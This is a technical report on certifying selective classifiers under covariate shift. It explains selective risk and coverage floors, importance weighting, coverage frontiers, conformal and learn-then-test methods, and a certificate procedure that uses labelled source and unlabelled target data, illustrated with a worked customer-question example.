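# Certified selective prediction under covariate shift: how many labelled and unlabelled samples it takes

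## What a selective classifier promises, and what shifted inputs change

A selective classifier is a machine-learning model that either makes a prediction or abstains on each input. A person or a slower system usually handles the inputs it abstains on. Suppose an operator uses one to answer customers' questions and commits to answering at least 60% of them, with at most 20% of those answers wrong. The operator has questions from last year with their correct answers, but this year's customers ask a different mix of questions, and nobody has yet marked any answers to those. Certified selective prediction under shift is the study of whether such data can show, before the system goes live, that it will meet both commitments, and how much data that takes.

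The labelled questions come from a distribution called the source, written P. The questions the system will actually face come from another, the target, written Q. Let S equal 1 when the classifier answers and 0 when it abstains, and let L equal 1 when its prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. Two averages over the target then describe the operator's commitment:

- coverage, the share of target inputs that the classifier answers: E_Q[S]
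- selective risk, the error rate among those answers: E_Q[L S] / E_Q[S]

Suppose 10,000 questions arrive and the system answers 7,000 of them, getting 1,300 wrong. Coverage is 70%, and selective risk is 1,300 / 7,000, or about 18.6%. Dividing the same errors by all 10,000 questions would give 13%, but any system can lower that figure just by answering fewer questions. The operator's 60% is the coverage floor β, and the 20% is the risk limit α.

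### Certificates and refusals

This report uses the formulation of the operator's problem in *Certify or Refuse*, an August 2026 preprint by Liu, Qiao and colleagues. According to the preprint, no earlier work separately determines how much labelled source data and how much unlabelled target data a coverage floor requires, so for now those results rest on this one paper. The procedure takes n labelled samples from the source, m unlabelled inputs from the target, and a threshold grid, which is a finite list of acceptance thresholds fixed before seeing the data. It either names a threshold and issues a certificate that, at this threshold, selective risk is at most α and coverage is at least β, or it refuses, which applies to the whole deployment rather than to one question as abstention does.

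A procedure is valid if, for any source, target and true error rates, it issues a false certificate with probability at most δ over the random draw of the data. The share of issued certificates that are false can still exceed δ. If no threshold on the grid can meet both limits, every issued certificate is false, and validity at δ = 0.05 ensures only that at most 5% of runs issue one.

Validity alone is also easy to achieve. A procedure that never certifies is valid, and so is one that certifies at random one time in twenty, regardless of the data. A useful procedure must have power too, the ability to certify when it should. Liu and colleagues require it to certify with probability at least one half in the situation under study.

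A certificate that limits only risk can also be meaningless. Suppose the system answers only the 50 questions in 10,000 that it is most confident about, and gets two wrong. Its selective risk is 4%, far inside the limit, but the staff still have to deal with the other 9,950 questions. A requirement on coverage alone is just as easy to satisfy, since the system can answer everything. The commitment is meaningful only when the same threshold must satisfy both limits.

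### From Chow to deep networks

Engineers encountered the reject option in machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned losses to errors, rejections and correct readings and derived the optimum rule from them. He also considered minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of d, the expected loss from answering is the probability that the most likely class is wrong, so the machine should answer exactly when that probability is at most d. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, likewise tie the threshold to the relative losses from error and rejection. Chow (1970) gave a general relation between the error and reject probabilities. All of this work assumes that the designer knows the distributions, so the question of how many samples are needed does not arise.

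*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines a positive result as a pair of bounds, one on risk and one on coverage, that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ for any distribution. These bounds cover both of the operator's promises, but only when the source and target distributions are the same. The paper mainly studies the extreme case in which the classifier must never err on the inputs it answers. It assumes that the labels are noise-free and come from some rule in a known class F. The learner keeps every rule in F that fits the n labelled examples and answers an input only if all of these rules agree on it. The true rule is among them, so a unanimous answer cannot be wrong. For a finite class, the share of inputs rejected shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no other error-free strategy covers more.

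Coverage can be worse for infinite hypothesis classes. El-Yaniv and Wiener exhibit a distribution on which any learner of linear classifiers that ensures zero risk must reject every input. A strict enough risk limit can therefore reduce coverage to zero even when the designer has made no mistakes. This is a better reason to state a minimum coverage explicitly than the worry that systems will abstain more than they need to.

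Real labels are noisy, and neural networks do not come from small finite classes. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore took the trained network as given and looked only for a threshold on its confidence. Their preferred confidence score is the largest softmax output, which must rank inputs sensibly but need not be an accurate probability. The aim is to maximise coverage while keeping selective risk below a target value. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model.

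The method sorts a labelled sample by confidence and runs a binary search over thresholds. At each step it counts the k samples above the threshold and the e errors among them, and solves for the error rate b at which e or fewer errors would occur with a small probability δ′:

Σ_{j=0}^{e} C(k, j) b^j (1 − b)^{k−j} = δ′

If b is below the target, the search tries a more permissive threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. With 100 accepted samples, no errors and δ′ = 0.05, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^100 = 0.05, so the strongest claim the samples support is an error rate of at most about 3%. Because the search looks at about log₂ n thresholds, the method divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among them. The published proof sketch treats each threshold as fixed, but the search chooses the next threshold based on labels it has already examined. Fixing a grid of thresholds in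 advance and dividing δ over all of them avoids this problem.

On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, Geifman and El-Yaniv reported a guarantee of 2% error with 99.9% probability at almost 60% coverage. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. On held-out images, ResNet-50 had 59.35% coverage and 1.89% error, while the older VGG-16 had 53.51% coverage. The measured errors support the claim, but the stated confidence looks too high for the reported counts. About 14,800 of some 25,000 calibration images passed the ResNet-50 threshold, and roughly 270 of those (1.81%) were errors. If the true rate were 2%, a count that low would occur about one time in twenty. Solving the equation above at 99.9% gives a limit nearer 2.2%, and slightly more once δ is divided among the search steps.

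For the operator, the more important limitation is that the guarantee sets no minimum coverage. The 59.35% was measured afterwards, so someone who had promised 60% coverage at 2% error would have learned of the shortfall only from that measurement. That gap has since been closed for the case without shift. Liu and colleagues credit Yu and Liu, also in 2026, with a joint certificate for risk and an acceptance floor, and do not claim that the floor certificate itself is new. The other limitation is the assumption that calibration images and future images come from the same distribution. The binomial equation treats each accepted calibration sample as a fair draw from the answers the system will later give, which is no longer true when the inputs shift.

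### Covariate shift and the density ratio

*Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of outputs given an input stays the same. In the example, customers ask particular questions more or less often than last year, but the classifier is as likely to err on each question as it was then. This is milder than a shift in which the right answers change as well, which may make old labels worthless. An election, for instance, can change the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?"

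Some authors use "covariate shift" more loosely. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, describe it as a change of inputs while the set of possible labels stays the same, and give the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and then shown paintings of cats. They correctly note that most evaluations of selective classifiers assume no shift. The derivation below needs a much stronger condition than an unchanged set of labels, because it requires the label probabilities for each input to stay the same.

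The density ratio, also called the importance weight, is w(x) = q(x) / p(x), where q(x) and p(x) are the frequencies of an input x in the target and in the source. It measures how much more common x is in the target than in the source. The ratio is bounded if it never exceeds some number B. It is unbounded if the target contains paintings but the source contains only photographs. The ratio is then infinite for paintings, and labelled photographs, however many there are, provide no direct observation of how often the classifier errs on a painting.

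In the simplest version of the operator's problem, questions fall into two groups, familiar and unfamiliar, and the mix of questions inside each group stays fixed.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of target | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Density ratio w | 0.5 | 3 | |
| Error rate | 10% | 30% | 14% on source, 22% on target |

Here B is 3. A system that answers every question errs on 14% of last year's questions, and with enough of those questions the binomial method would certify it at the 20% limit. It errs on 22% of this year's questions, even though its error rate in each group is the same as before.

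### Turning source averages into target averages

The repair is to count each source sample w times. Take any quantity h that depends on an input and its label, and write h̄(x) for its average at input x. Then

E_P[w h] = Σ_x p(x) · (q(x) / p(x)) · h̄(x) = Σ_x q(x) · h̄(x) = E_Q[h].

The source frequency cancels. This requires h̄(x) to be the same under both distributions, which is the covariate shift assumption, and every input the target can produce to have some chance of appearing in the source. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting* (2024) traces the idea to importance sampling in computational statistics. Sugiyama and colleagues use the same cancellation to correct cross-validation, the standard way of estimating error on held-out data, and point out that it holds for any loss, including the right-or-wrong loss used here.

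Suppose the operator has 1,000 labelled source questions that match the table exactly: 800 familiar ones with 80 errors, and 200 unfamiliar ones with 60 errors. The unweighted error rate is 140 / 1,000, or 14%. Weighting each familiar error by 0.5 and each unfamiliar error by 3 gives 80 × 0.5 + 60 × 3 = 220, and 220 / 1,000 is 22%, the error rate on the target.

Ignoring the weights can greatly increase test error, even in simple problems. In one simulation, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to 150 points from a curved function, with the test inputs lying to one side of the training inputs. They used cross-validation to choose a tuning parameter. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version. The best available choice of the parameter would have given 0.069.

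Weighting makes the estimate right on average, but noisier than one from 1,000 labelled target questions would be. Only 200 of the operator's 1,000 samples are unfamiliar questions, although such questions make up most of the target, and one extra error on an unfamiliar question moves the estimate six times as far as one extra error on a familiar question. The bound B caps how much any single sample can count.

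### The risk limit as one linear condition

Selective risk is a ratio of two unknown averages, which is awkward to test directly. As long as coverage is positive, one can multiply through by it:

E_Q[L S] / E_Q[S] ≤ α  ⇔  E_Q[L S] ≤ α E_Q[S]  ⇔  E_Q[S (L − α)] ≤ 0.

Applying the weighting identity with h = S (L − α) moves the last expression to the source:

E_P[w S (L − α)] ≤ 0.

Liu and colleagues, who build their certificate on this condition, credit the linear form to earlier work by Wang and colleagues. With α at 20%, each wrong answer adds 0.8 times its weight to the total, each correct answer subtracts 0.2 times its weight, and abstentions add nothing. At equal weights, four correct answers therefore offset one error. Checking the risk limit now means checking whether the mean of one bounded variable, computed from labelled source data and known weights, is at most zero.

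If the system answers everything, the familiar questions contribute 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.04 and the unfamiliar ones 0.2 × 3 × (0.3 − 0.2) = +0.06. The total is +0.02, so the risk exceeds the limit. If the system instead answers all familiar questions and each unfamiliar one with probability 1/2, the second term halves to +0.03 and the total becomes −0.01, so the risk is within the limit. Coverage on the target is 40% + 30% = 70%. Dividing −0.01 by 0.7 gives −0.014, so the selective risk is 18.6%, which is 1.4 percentage points below the 20% limit. Answering only the familiar questions would lower the risk to 10%, but coverage would fall to 40%, which breaks the promise on coverage. The coverage frontier is the highest coverage that any selection rule can reach within the risk limit.

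Multiplying through by coverage lets a system that answers nothing meet the condition, because S = 0 everywhere and the linear expression is exactly zero. Liu and colleagues exclude this system by defining selective risk as infinite at zero coverage. In practice, the minimum-coverage floor matters more, because it also excludes a system that answers only 50 questions in 10,000.

### What each kind of data can show

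The operator can check coverage without labels by running the classifier on m unlabelled questions from this year, counting how many clear the threshold, and computing a lower confidence limit on the share. If 640 of 1,000 clear it, the 95% lower limit is about 61%, which meets the 60% floor. If only 610 do, the limit is between 58% and 59%, which falls short. More unlabelled questions would settle whether coverage meets the floor, and they are usually easy to collect because they arrive without extra work.

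Estimating selective risk requires knowing which answers are wrong, and only the n labelled source samples provide that information. They can be used to estimate risk on the target only through the weights. When the weights are known exactly, the labelled data are enough to test the linear condition. They can also provide a second estimate of coverage, because E_P[w S] equals E_Q[S].

Usually nobody supplies the weights w. With two named groups, the operator can find w by counting. In the example, 20% of last year's questions were unfamiliar and 60% of this year's are, so w is 3 for unfamiliar questions. Free-text questions rarely repeat, so someone has to sort them into groups before counting. The grouping gives the right weights only if w is constant within each group.

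## How much coverage a given error limit allows

If the floor lies above the coverage frontier β*, an operator cannot keep the promise, even knowing exactly which questions will arrive and how likely the classifier is to get each one wrong. More data cannot help, so the operator has to improve the classifier, relax the risk limit or lower the floor. This can easily happen in practice. On real question-answering data, Liu and colleagues estimated frontiers well below the floor they had set.

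One of their proofs starts from a target distribution with two groups of questions. The risk limit is still 20% and the coverage floor is still 60%. In one version of the construction, 30% of the questions are easy and the classifier errs on 13% of them, while the other 70% are hard and it errs on 26%. Answering every question gives an error rate of 22.1%, which is over the limit. Answering only the easy ones lowers the error rate to 13%, but coverage is then 30%, half the floor.

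The highest coverage the operator can reach between these two policies follows from counting errors. Of 10,000 questions, 3,000 are easy. The classifier gets 390 of these wrong and the limit permits 600 errors, which leaves 210 to spare. Every 100 hard questions it answers add 26 errors but raise the number permitted by only 20, so they use up 6 of the spare errors. The classifier can therefore answer 3,500 hard questions, or 6,500 questions in all, without exceeding the limit. This puts the frontier at 65%, so a floor of 60% is narrowly achievable.

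### The error budget

The same count works for any target. Let η(x) be the probability that the classifier's answer to input x is wrong. Sort the target inputs from safest to riskiest, and let η*(u) be the error probability of the input at position u, where u runs from 0 to 1. In the example, η* is 0.13 up to u = 0.30 and 0.26 after that. The budget at coverage c is

φ(c) = αc − ∫₀ᶜ η*(u) du,

the errors that the limit permits minus the errors the classifier makes when it answers the safest share c of the target. It is the linear risk condition E_Q[S (L − α)] ≤ 0 with the sign reversed, applied to that particular rule. The frontier β* is the largest c at which φ(c) ≥ 0.

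In the example, the budget climbs to 0.30 × (0.20 − 0.13) = 0.021 at 30% coverage. It then falls by 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06 per unit of coverage and reaches zero at 0.30 + 0.021 / 0.06 = 0.65. Repeating the calculation for other risk limits shows how sharply the frontier can move:

| Risk limit α | Frontier β* |
|---|---|
| 12% | 0% |
| 13% | 30% |
| 16% | 39% |
| 18% | 48.75% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 22% | 97.5% |
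| 22.1% or more | 100% |

Tightening the error limit from 20% to 18% makes the 60% coverage floor unattainable, because the error rate on easy questions is then less far below the limit and the rate on hard questions is further above it. Improving the classifier so that its error rate on hard questions fell from 26% to 24% would raise the maximum coverage at a 20% limit from 65% to 82.5%.

The source distribution does not appear in the formula, so a shift affects the frontier only by changing the mix of target inputs. In the earlier example, the classifier has an error rate of 10% on familiar questions and 30% on unfamiliar ones, and the limit is 20%. On last year's mix, it could answer every question with 14% error. On this year's mix, only 40% of questions are familiar. Answering all of them leaves a slack of 0.4 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.04, and answering unfamiliar questions uses 0.10 of slack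 per unit of coverage. The classifier can therefore answer unfamiliar questions that make up another 40% of the mix, so the frontier is 80%.

### Why the safest inputs come first

The definition of φ relies on the fact that answering the safest inputs gives the fewest errors at any given coverage. If a rule that answers a share c of the target answers some inputs while rejecting safer ones, swapping equal shares of the two lowers the number of errors and leaves coverage unchanged. When no such swap is possible, the rule is answering the safest share c. So no rule with coverage c can make fewer errors than ∫₀ᶜ η*(u) du, and if φ(c) is negative, every such rule breaks the limit.

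This is a fractional knapsack problem. Each slice of traffic has a value equal to its share of the target and a weight equal to that share times η − α. Slices with error below α have negative weight, so accepting them makes room for others. The best strategy takes slices in order of weight per unit of value, lowest first, and may take only part of the last one. The problem solved by the Neyman–Pearson lemma in hypothesis testing has the same structure, with one linear quantity to maximise under one linear constraint, and its solution is also a threshold rule. Liu and colleagues rely on Dantzig and Wald's 1951 treatment of the general case.

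If the operator's system cannot distinguish between hard questions, it can reach 65% coverage only by answering each one with probability 1/2. A deterministic rule would have to answer all of them or none, so its coverage frontier would be 30%.

### Slack and the frontier margin

The slack s = β* − β is the distance between the frontier and the requested floor, here 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05. At 60% coverage the budget is 0.021 − 0.30 × 0.06 = 0.003, or 30 errors in 10,000 questions. The selective risk is 19.5%, so there would have to be enough labelled data to distinguish that rate from one over 20%.

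How much budget a given slack leaves depends on the frontier margin κ, the amount by which the error rate of the inputs just below the frontier exceeds α. The formal condition requires φ(β*) = 0 and η*(u) ≥ α + κ for almost every u between β* − s₀ and β*, for some positive κ and s₀. For any slack s up to s₀, the budget at the floor is then at least κs:

φ(β* − s) = φ(β* − s) − φ(β*) = ∫ from β* − s to β* of (η*(u) − α) du

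≥ κs.

In the example, κ is 0.06 and the bound is exact, at 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003. The budget is also at most (1 − α)s, because no error probability exceeds 1. The budget therefore shrinks in proportion to the slack, and the size of the labelled sample needed for a certificate depends on κs.

The error probability must exceed α by at least κ everywhere between the floor and the frontier, not only at the frontier. Suppose that η*(u) = 0.5u, so error probability rises steadily through the traffic. At α = 0.20 the frontier is 80%, where the error probability is 40%, or 0.20 above the limit. With a floor of 60%, a margin of 0.20 would give a lower bound of 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 on the budget, but the actual budget is 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03. The smallest excess between 60% and 80% coverage is 0.10, which gives a correct bound of 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02.

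When the frontier is below 100%, a margin exists if the classifier's error probability is below α on some positive share of the target. These inputs create a positive budget, which can return to zero only if later inputs have error probabilities above α. Because the inputs are sorted by risk, every input from the first one above α to the frontier is at least as risky as that first one.

The condition fails if no share of the target has error below α, as in the 13% row of the table. There the easy questions sit exactly at the limit, so φ is zero from 0% to 30% coverage and lowering the floor frees no budget. At 12%, even the easy questions exceed the limit and the frontier is zero. The definition also excludes a target on which the classifier can answer everything with budget left over, but in that case the limit doesn't restrict coverage. Liu and colleagues call the margin generic for these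 reasons, while noting that κ may be arbitrarily small. A tiny margin satisfies every assumption, but certification then requires many samples.

### What a threshold grid can reach

A certified threshold must come from the grid, so the attainable frontier is what matters to the operator. This is the highest coverage among grid thresholds with selective risk at most α. It cannot exceed β* and can be much lower.

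Suppose the thresholds answer the safest 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of this year's questions. Coverage of 70% breaks the risk limit, so the attainable frontier is 50%. The operator will be refused a 60% floor, even though a threshold at 62% would have met it. Adding thresholds helps only if they are in the right place. A grid with steps of 1% that stops at 55% would also miss the 60% floor. For a correctly ordered score, Liu and colleagues show that it is sufficient to keep every gap between attainable coverages smaller than s/8 and have at least one coverage within a gap's width below β*. The attainable frontier is then at most one gap below β*. In the example, the gaps would have to be under 0.625 percentage points. This is awkward to arrange because the operator fixes thresholds on the score before seeing the data, while the coverage each one produces depends on the target.

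Their guarantees that a certificate will be issued require only one threshold with coverage between β + s/4 and β* − s/4 and a budget of at least κs/8. In the example, a threshold at 62% coverage is enough, because 62% lies between 61.25% and 63.75% and the threshold's budget of 0.0018 is well above the required 0.000375.

With a coarse grid, the risk budget is also no longer proportional to the slack. If the attainable coverages are 55% and 62%, any floor above 55% and up to 62% requires the 62% threshold. Lowering the floor from 61% to 56% therefore leaves the risk budget at 0.0018, but lowering it to 55% raises the budget to 0.006. If the only eligible threshold gives exactly 65% coverage, its budget is zero and no finite labelled sample is enough.

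Even an infinitely fine grid of thresholds cannot compensate for a confidence score that orders questions badly. If the score is unrelated to difficulty, the answered questions have an error rate of 22.1% at every threshold, so the attainable frontier is zero. Milder ranking mistakes can also reduce coverage. Suppose the score ranks a third of the easy questions last, behind all the hard ones. The remaining easy questions provide an error budget of 0.014, which is enough to answer hard questions amounting to 23.3% of traffic, so the attainable frontier is 43.3%.

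Some ordering mistakes, however, do not lower the frontier. Suppose the score instead ranks hard questions amounting to 20% of traffic ahead of all the easy ones. The score is poor at low coverage, where its selective risk is 26%. But at 65% coverage the system answers all the easy questions and half the hard ones, just as it would with a perfect ordering. Ordering mistakes among the accepted inputs do no harm, because selective risk depends only on which inputs are accepted.

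### Three formulations, one form of rule

Operators do not always begin with a risk limit. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Průša and Voráček compare three ways of posing the problem when the distribution is known. Each leads to a rule that answers inputs whose error probability is below some threshold, rejects those above it, and answers those exactly at it with a fixed probability. On the two groups above, the three formulations give:

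| Formulation | What the operator fixes | What the rule optimises | Share of hard questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | Rejection cost, here 0.26 per question | Lowest expected loss | Any share |
| Bounded-improvement | Selective risk at most 20% | Highest coverage | 1/2 |
| Bounded-abstention | Coverage at least 60% | Lowest selective risk | 3/7 |

All three rules answer every easy question and have their threshold at an error probability of 0.26. In the bounded-improvement case, the proof calculates the answering probability by dividing the slack accumulated below the threshold by the slack that answering every question at the threshold would use, here 0.021 / 0.042. The lowest selective risk at 60% coverage is 19.5%, which is under 20%, so the floor must lie below the frontier. A pair of limits is therefore feasible under the bounded-improvement formulation exactly when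 it is feasible under the bounded-abstention formulation.

An operator cannot always swap one of the three models for another by choosing the right cost, although Franc and colleagues call them equivalent because they lead to the same prediction strategy. With a rejection cost between 0.13 and 0.26, the best rule answers only the easy questions, and with a cost above 0.26 it answers everything. At exactly 0.26 the two options are equally good, so no cost singles out 60% or 65% coverage. Someone who has promised a minimum coverage needs to state it directly.

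Parts of this result are older, since Chow's 1957 work covered a fixed rejection rate. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Denis and Hebiri rederived the optimal classifier for that case in 2015. The later analysis allows any number of classes and any loss, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a selection rule to be optimal. It also covers any fixed classifier, including one whose predictions are not optimal. This matters in practice because an operator usually has a trained network and can choose only when to let it answer.

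The rule depends only on the order of the error probabilities. Franc and colleagues call an uncertainty score proper if it ranks inputs with a lower error probability ahead of those with a higher one. They give two ways to learn such a score. One is to train a model to predict the classifier's loss on each input. The other is to minimise a smooth surrogate for the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, which equals the area under the risk–coverage curve.

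That average, a common way to compare scores, can mislead an operator with a fixed error limit. The score that ranks a third of the easy questions last has the better average, 19.1% compared with 21.8% for the score that puts some hard questions first. But at the 20% limit it reaches only 43.3% coverage, while the other reaches 65%.

Both learning methods are Fisher consistent, so they would recover a proper score if they could minimise expected loss under the true distribution over all possible scores. This does not bound the error after n examples. To choose a threshold from a finite sample, Franc and colleagues refer to Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, which has no coverage floor. They also analyse only a single distribution, so their results do not address labels collected before a shift. In the running example, the operator would still need to know how many of last year's labelled questions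 it takes to distinguish an error rate of 19.5% from one above 20%, and how many of this year's unlabelled questions it takes to confirm 60% coverage.

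## Certificates when the density ratio is known

An operator who knows the density ratio exactly can weight last year's marked questions by it and use them in place of marked questions from this year. The weighting removes the bias, leaving only sampling error. Several statistical methods bound that error under covariate shift, but most limit mistakes without ensuring that the system answers any particular share of questions.

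### Guarantees averaged over all inputs

Conformal prediction gives each input a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. It scores how badly each label fits the input and includes every label that scores below a cutoff. The method chooses the cutoff so that about 90% of the true labels in the calibration data (labelled data set aside for this purpose) score below it. If a new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, and the cutoff includes a small correction for sample size, the set contains the true label with probability at least 90%.

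Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift in 2019. If we see the n calibration inputs and the new input without knowing which is new, each is equally likely to be the new one when there is no shift, but under shift the probability for input i is proportional to its weight w(X_i). The method therefore sets the cutoff so that 90% of the total weight, rather than 90% of the samples, falls below it. In an experiment on robot movements in *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), unweighted sets built for 90% coverage contained the true outcome 55.0% of the time under the strongest shift, compared with 91.0% for sets that used the known weights.

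The guarantee is marginal, so the 90% is an average over random draws of both the calibration sample and the new input. The rate may be lower for an operator's particular calibration sample. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds Under Covariate Shift* bounds the probability of such shortfalls.

Averaging over inputs is a bigger problem for an operator who abstains. In conformal papers, the 90% "coverage" is the share of sets that contain the true label, not the share of questions the system answers. Suppose the operator answers only when the set contains a single label, which happens for 40% of questions. The sets may miss the true label on 10% of all questions. If all those misses fall on answered questions, the selective risk is 10/40, or 25%.

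*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the approach from missed labels to any bounded loss that can only fall as a setting λ becomes more cautious. Under covariate shift, it chooses the least cautious λ for which

[Σ w(X_i) L_i(λ) + w(x) b] / [Σ w(X_i) + w(x)] ≤ α,

where x is the new input and b is the largest possible loss. The method counts the new input as if its loss were the worst possible. An operator could define the loss as 1 when the system answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The method would then keep wrong answers below 20% of all questions, which a system that answers nothing also achieves.

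The operator's actual risk condition uses S(L − α), which does not qualify as a loss here because relaxing the threshold to include one more question lowers it by α if the answer is right and raises it by 1 − α if the answer is wrong. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) drops the requirement that a stricter threshold always reduces the loss, but its guarantee under shift again holds in expectation over both the calibration sample and the new input. *Generalization and Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Zecchin, Hellström and colleagues, 2025) also studies risk averaged over all inputs.

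### Choosing which answers to trust in a batch

Conformal selection comes closer to what the operator needs, because it limits errors among the chosen answers. For each new question, it tests the hypothesis that the system's answer is wrong, and it releases the answer only if it rejects that hypothesis. Suppose a lower score means that an answer looks safer. Without shift, the p-value for a new question is

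(1 + number of calibration errors with a score at or below the new one) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means that few past errors looked as safe as this answer. For a batch of m questions, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and the system answers the k questions with the smallest p-values.

Jin and Candès adapted conformal selection to covariate shift in 2023 by weighting the calibration examples. Their method, weighted conformalized selection, modifies the selection step because the weighted p-values may lack the positive dependence that the usual proof for Benjamini–Hochberg requires. The method guarantees that the expected share of wrong answers among those selected is at most α. The number of answers selected depends on the data and the score, and it can be zero.

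Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, replace p-values with e-values, which also handle losses between 0 and 1. In their method, SCoRE, each new question receives a number E ≥ 0 that satisfies

E[L · E] ≤ 1,

where the outer E denotes an expectation and L is the unknown loss. Since the product is at most 1 on average, a large e-value is evidence that the loss is small.

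Suppose the system answers whenever the e-value is at least 1/α. On every answered question, α times the e-value is at least 1, so the loss L is at most αL times the e-value. The system incurs no loss on other questions, so taking expectations gives E[L S] ≤ α. This bounds wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of answered questions, so it is still not a bound on selective risk.

To bound the error rate among the answers, the cutoff has to depend on how many questions the system answers. The e-BH procedure, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, finds the largest k for which at least k questions have e-values of m/(αk) or more, and answers those questions. An answered question with loss L contributes L/k to the average loss, and this contribution is at most (α/m) times L times the question's e-value. Summing over the m questions and taking expectations shows that the expected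 average loss is at most α.

For a batch of 10 questions and α = 0.2, the cutoff for answering k questions is 50/k. If the e-values are 30, 14, 12, 11, 10 and five values of 4, the system answers five questions, because five e-values reach 50/5 = 10. Answering six would require six values of at least 50/6 ≈ 8.3. If the largest e-value were 9 and the rest were 4, the system would answer none.

An e-value with the right property can come directly from the calibration data. Let A_i be 1 if question i scores below a cutoff that treats all n + 1 questions alike, and let W be their total weight. The e-value for the new question is

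W A_new / Σ w_i L_i A_i,

with the sum running over all n + 1 questions. Given the questions in no particular order, question i is the new one with probability w_i/W. The expected product of loss and e-value is therefore Σ (w_i/W) · W L_i A_i / Σ w_j L_j A_j, which is 1 whenever the denominator is positive. The new loss is unknown, so a working procedure takes the smallest e-value over all its possible values. With every weight equal to 1, this is the construction that Bai and Jin use to bound wrong answers as a share of all questions. They build the e-values for selective risk from the same idea with a different cutoff, and extend the framework to covariate shift.

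A bound on the expected error rate is weaker than a certificate. An expected rate of 20% could mean that half of all batches have no errors and the other half have error rates of 40%. The bound also applies to the current batch rather than to a threshold that the operator will use all year, although Bai and Jin note that their measure approaches the ordinary selective risk for large batches. The score does not affect validity, but it determines how many questions the system answers, and the method sets no minimum for that number.

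### Certifying one threshold with high probability

For each threshold on a fixed list, the learn-then-test framework tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α, with a correction for the number of tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold for which the test rejects this hypothesis has risk at most α, so the operator may choose any of them. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework by multiplying each calibration loss by its importance weight.

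Almeida and colleagues compare weighting with rejection sampling, which keeps each source sample with probability w/B. The retained samples follow the target distribution, but on average only one in B is kept. With B = 3, an operator with 1,000 labelled questions would keep about 333. In their tests on synthetic fraud detection and image classification, weighting was consistently less conservative.

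According to Liu and colleagues, one of the theorems in that work covers the target risk conditional on an event, which is the selective risk when the event is that the system answers. An operator could therefore certify, with 95% confidence, that at most 20% of the answers given at a chosen threshold will be wrong. The operator could also choose, among the thresholds that pass, the one at which the system answers the most questions, but would have no certified figure for coverage.

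Existing statistical methods are enough to add such a figure. Learn-then-test can control several risks at once, and a coverage floor of 60% is equivalent to a 40% limit on the share of questions the system leaves unanswered.

### The joint certificate without shift

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) certifies risk and a coverage floor together when the source and target distributions are the same. It splits the data into three parts, using one to train the model, one to fix the candidate thresholds, and one only for certification. Jiamiao Liu is also an author of *Certify or Refuse*, so this preprint is not independent of that work.

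For each candidate, the procedure computes an upper confidence bound on the mean of S(L − α) and a lower bound on coverage. A candidate passes if the upper bound is at most zero and the lower bound reaches the coverage floor. The procedure also computes a lower bound on utility, defined as the value of the answers minus the penalty for abstaining, and uses it to choose among the candidates that pass. If none passes, it returns "infeasible".

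The bound on risk is an empirical-Bernstein bound, which uses the sample variance as well as the range of possible values. This helps when the system answers few questions, because each abstention contributes zero to S(L − α), so the variance falls with coverage even though the range does not. The margin needed on selective risk therefore grows like 1/√floor as the floor falls, compared with 1/floor for a bound based on the range alone. At a 4% floor, these factors are 5 and 25.

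Yu and Liu also prove that a candidate will pass with high probability if its risk is far enough below the limit and its coverage is at least twice the floor. No candidate can meet the coverage condition when the floor is above 50%, so this power guarantee doesn't apply to an operator with a 60% floor. The certificate remains valid and may well be issued, but the theorem no longer gives conditions under which that is likely. Even at a 30% floor, with 50 candidates, a 20% risk limit and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 16,400 samples before an error-free candidate qualifies for the guarantee.

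### The certificate with known weights

Liu and colleagues add importance weights and analyse coverage near the floor. Their procedure needs the exact weights, an upper bound B on them, a grid of thresholds fixed in advance, n labelled source samples and m unlabelled target inputs. It divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among its bounds, so each gets δ′ = δ / (4 × number of thresholds).

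1. For each threshold and each labelled sample, compute Z = w S (L − α).
2. Compute the upper confidence bound U = Z̄ + √(2V̂ log(2/δ′)/n) + 7B log(2/δ′) / (3(n − 1)), where Z̄ and V̂ are the sample mean and variance. The threshold passes the risk test if U ≤ 0.
3. Compute a lower bound on coverage from the unlabelled target inputs, using the same kind of formula. Compute another from the labelled source inputs by averaging w S, whose mean equals target coverage. The threshold passes the coverage test if the larger of the two bounds is positive and at least β.
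4. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, return the one with the highest lower bound on coverage. If there are none, refuse.

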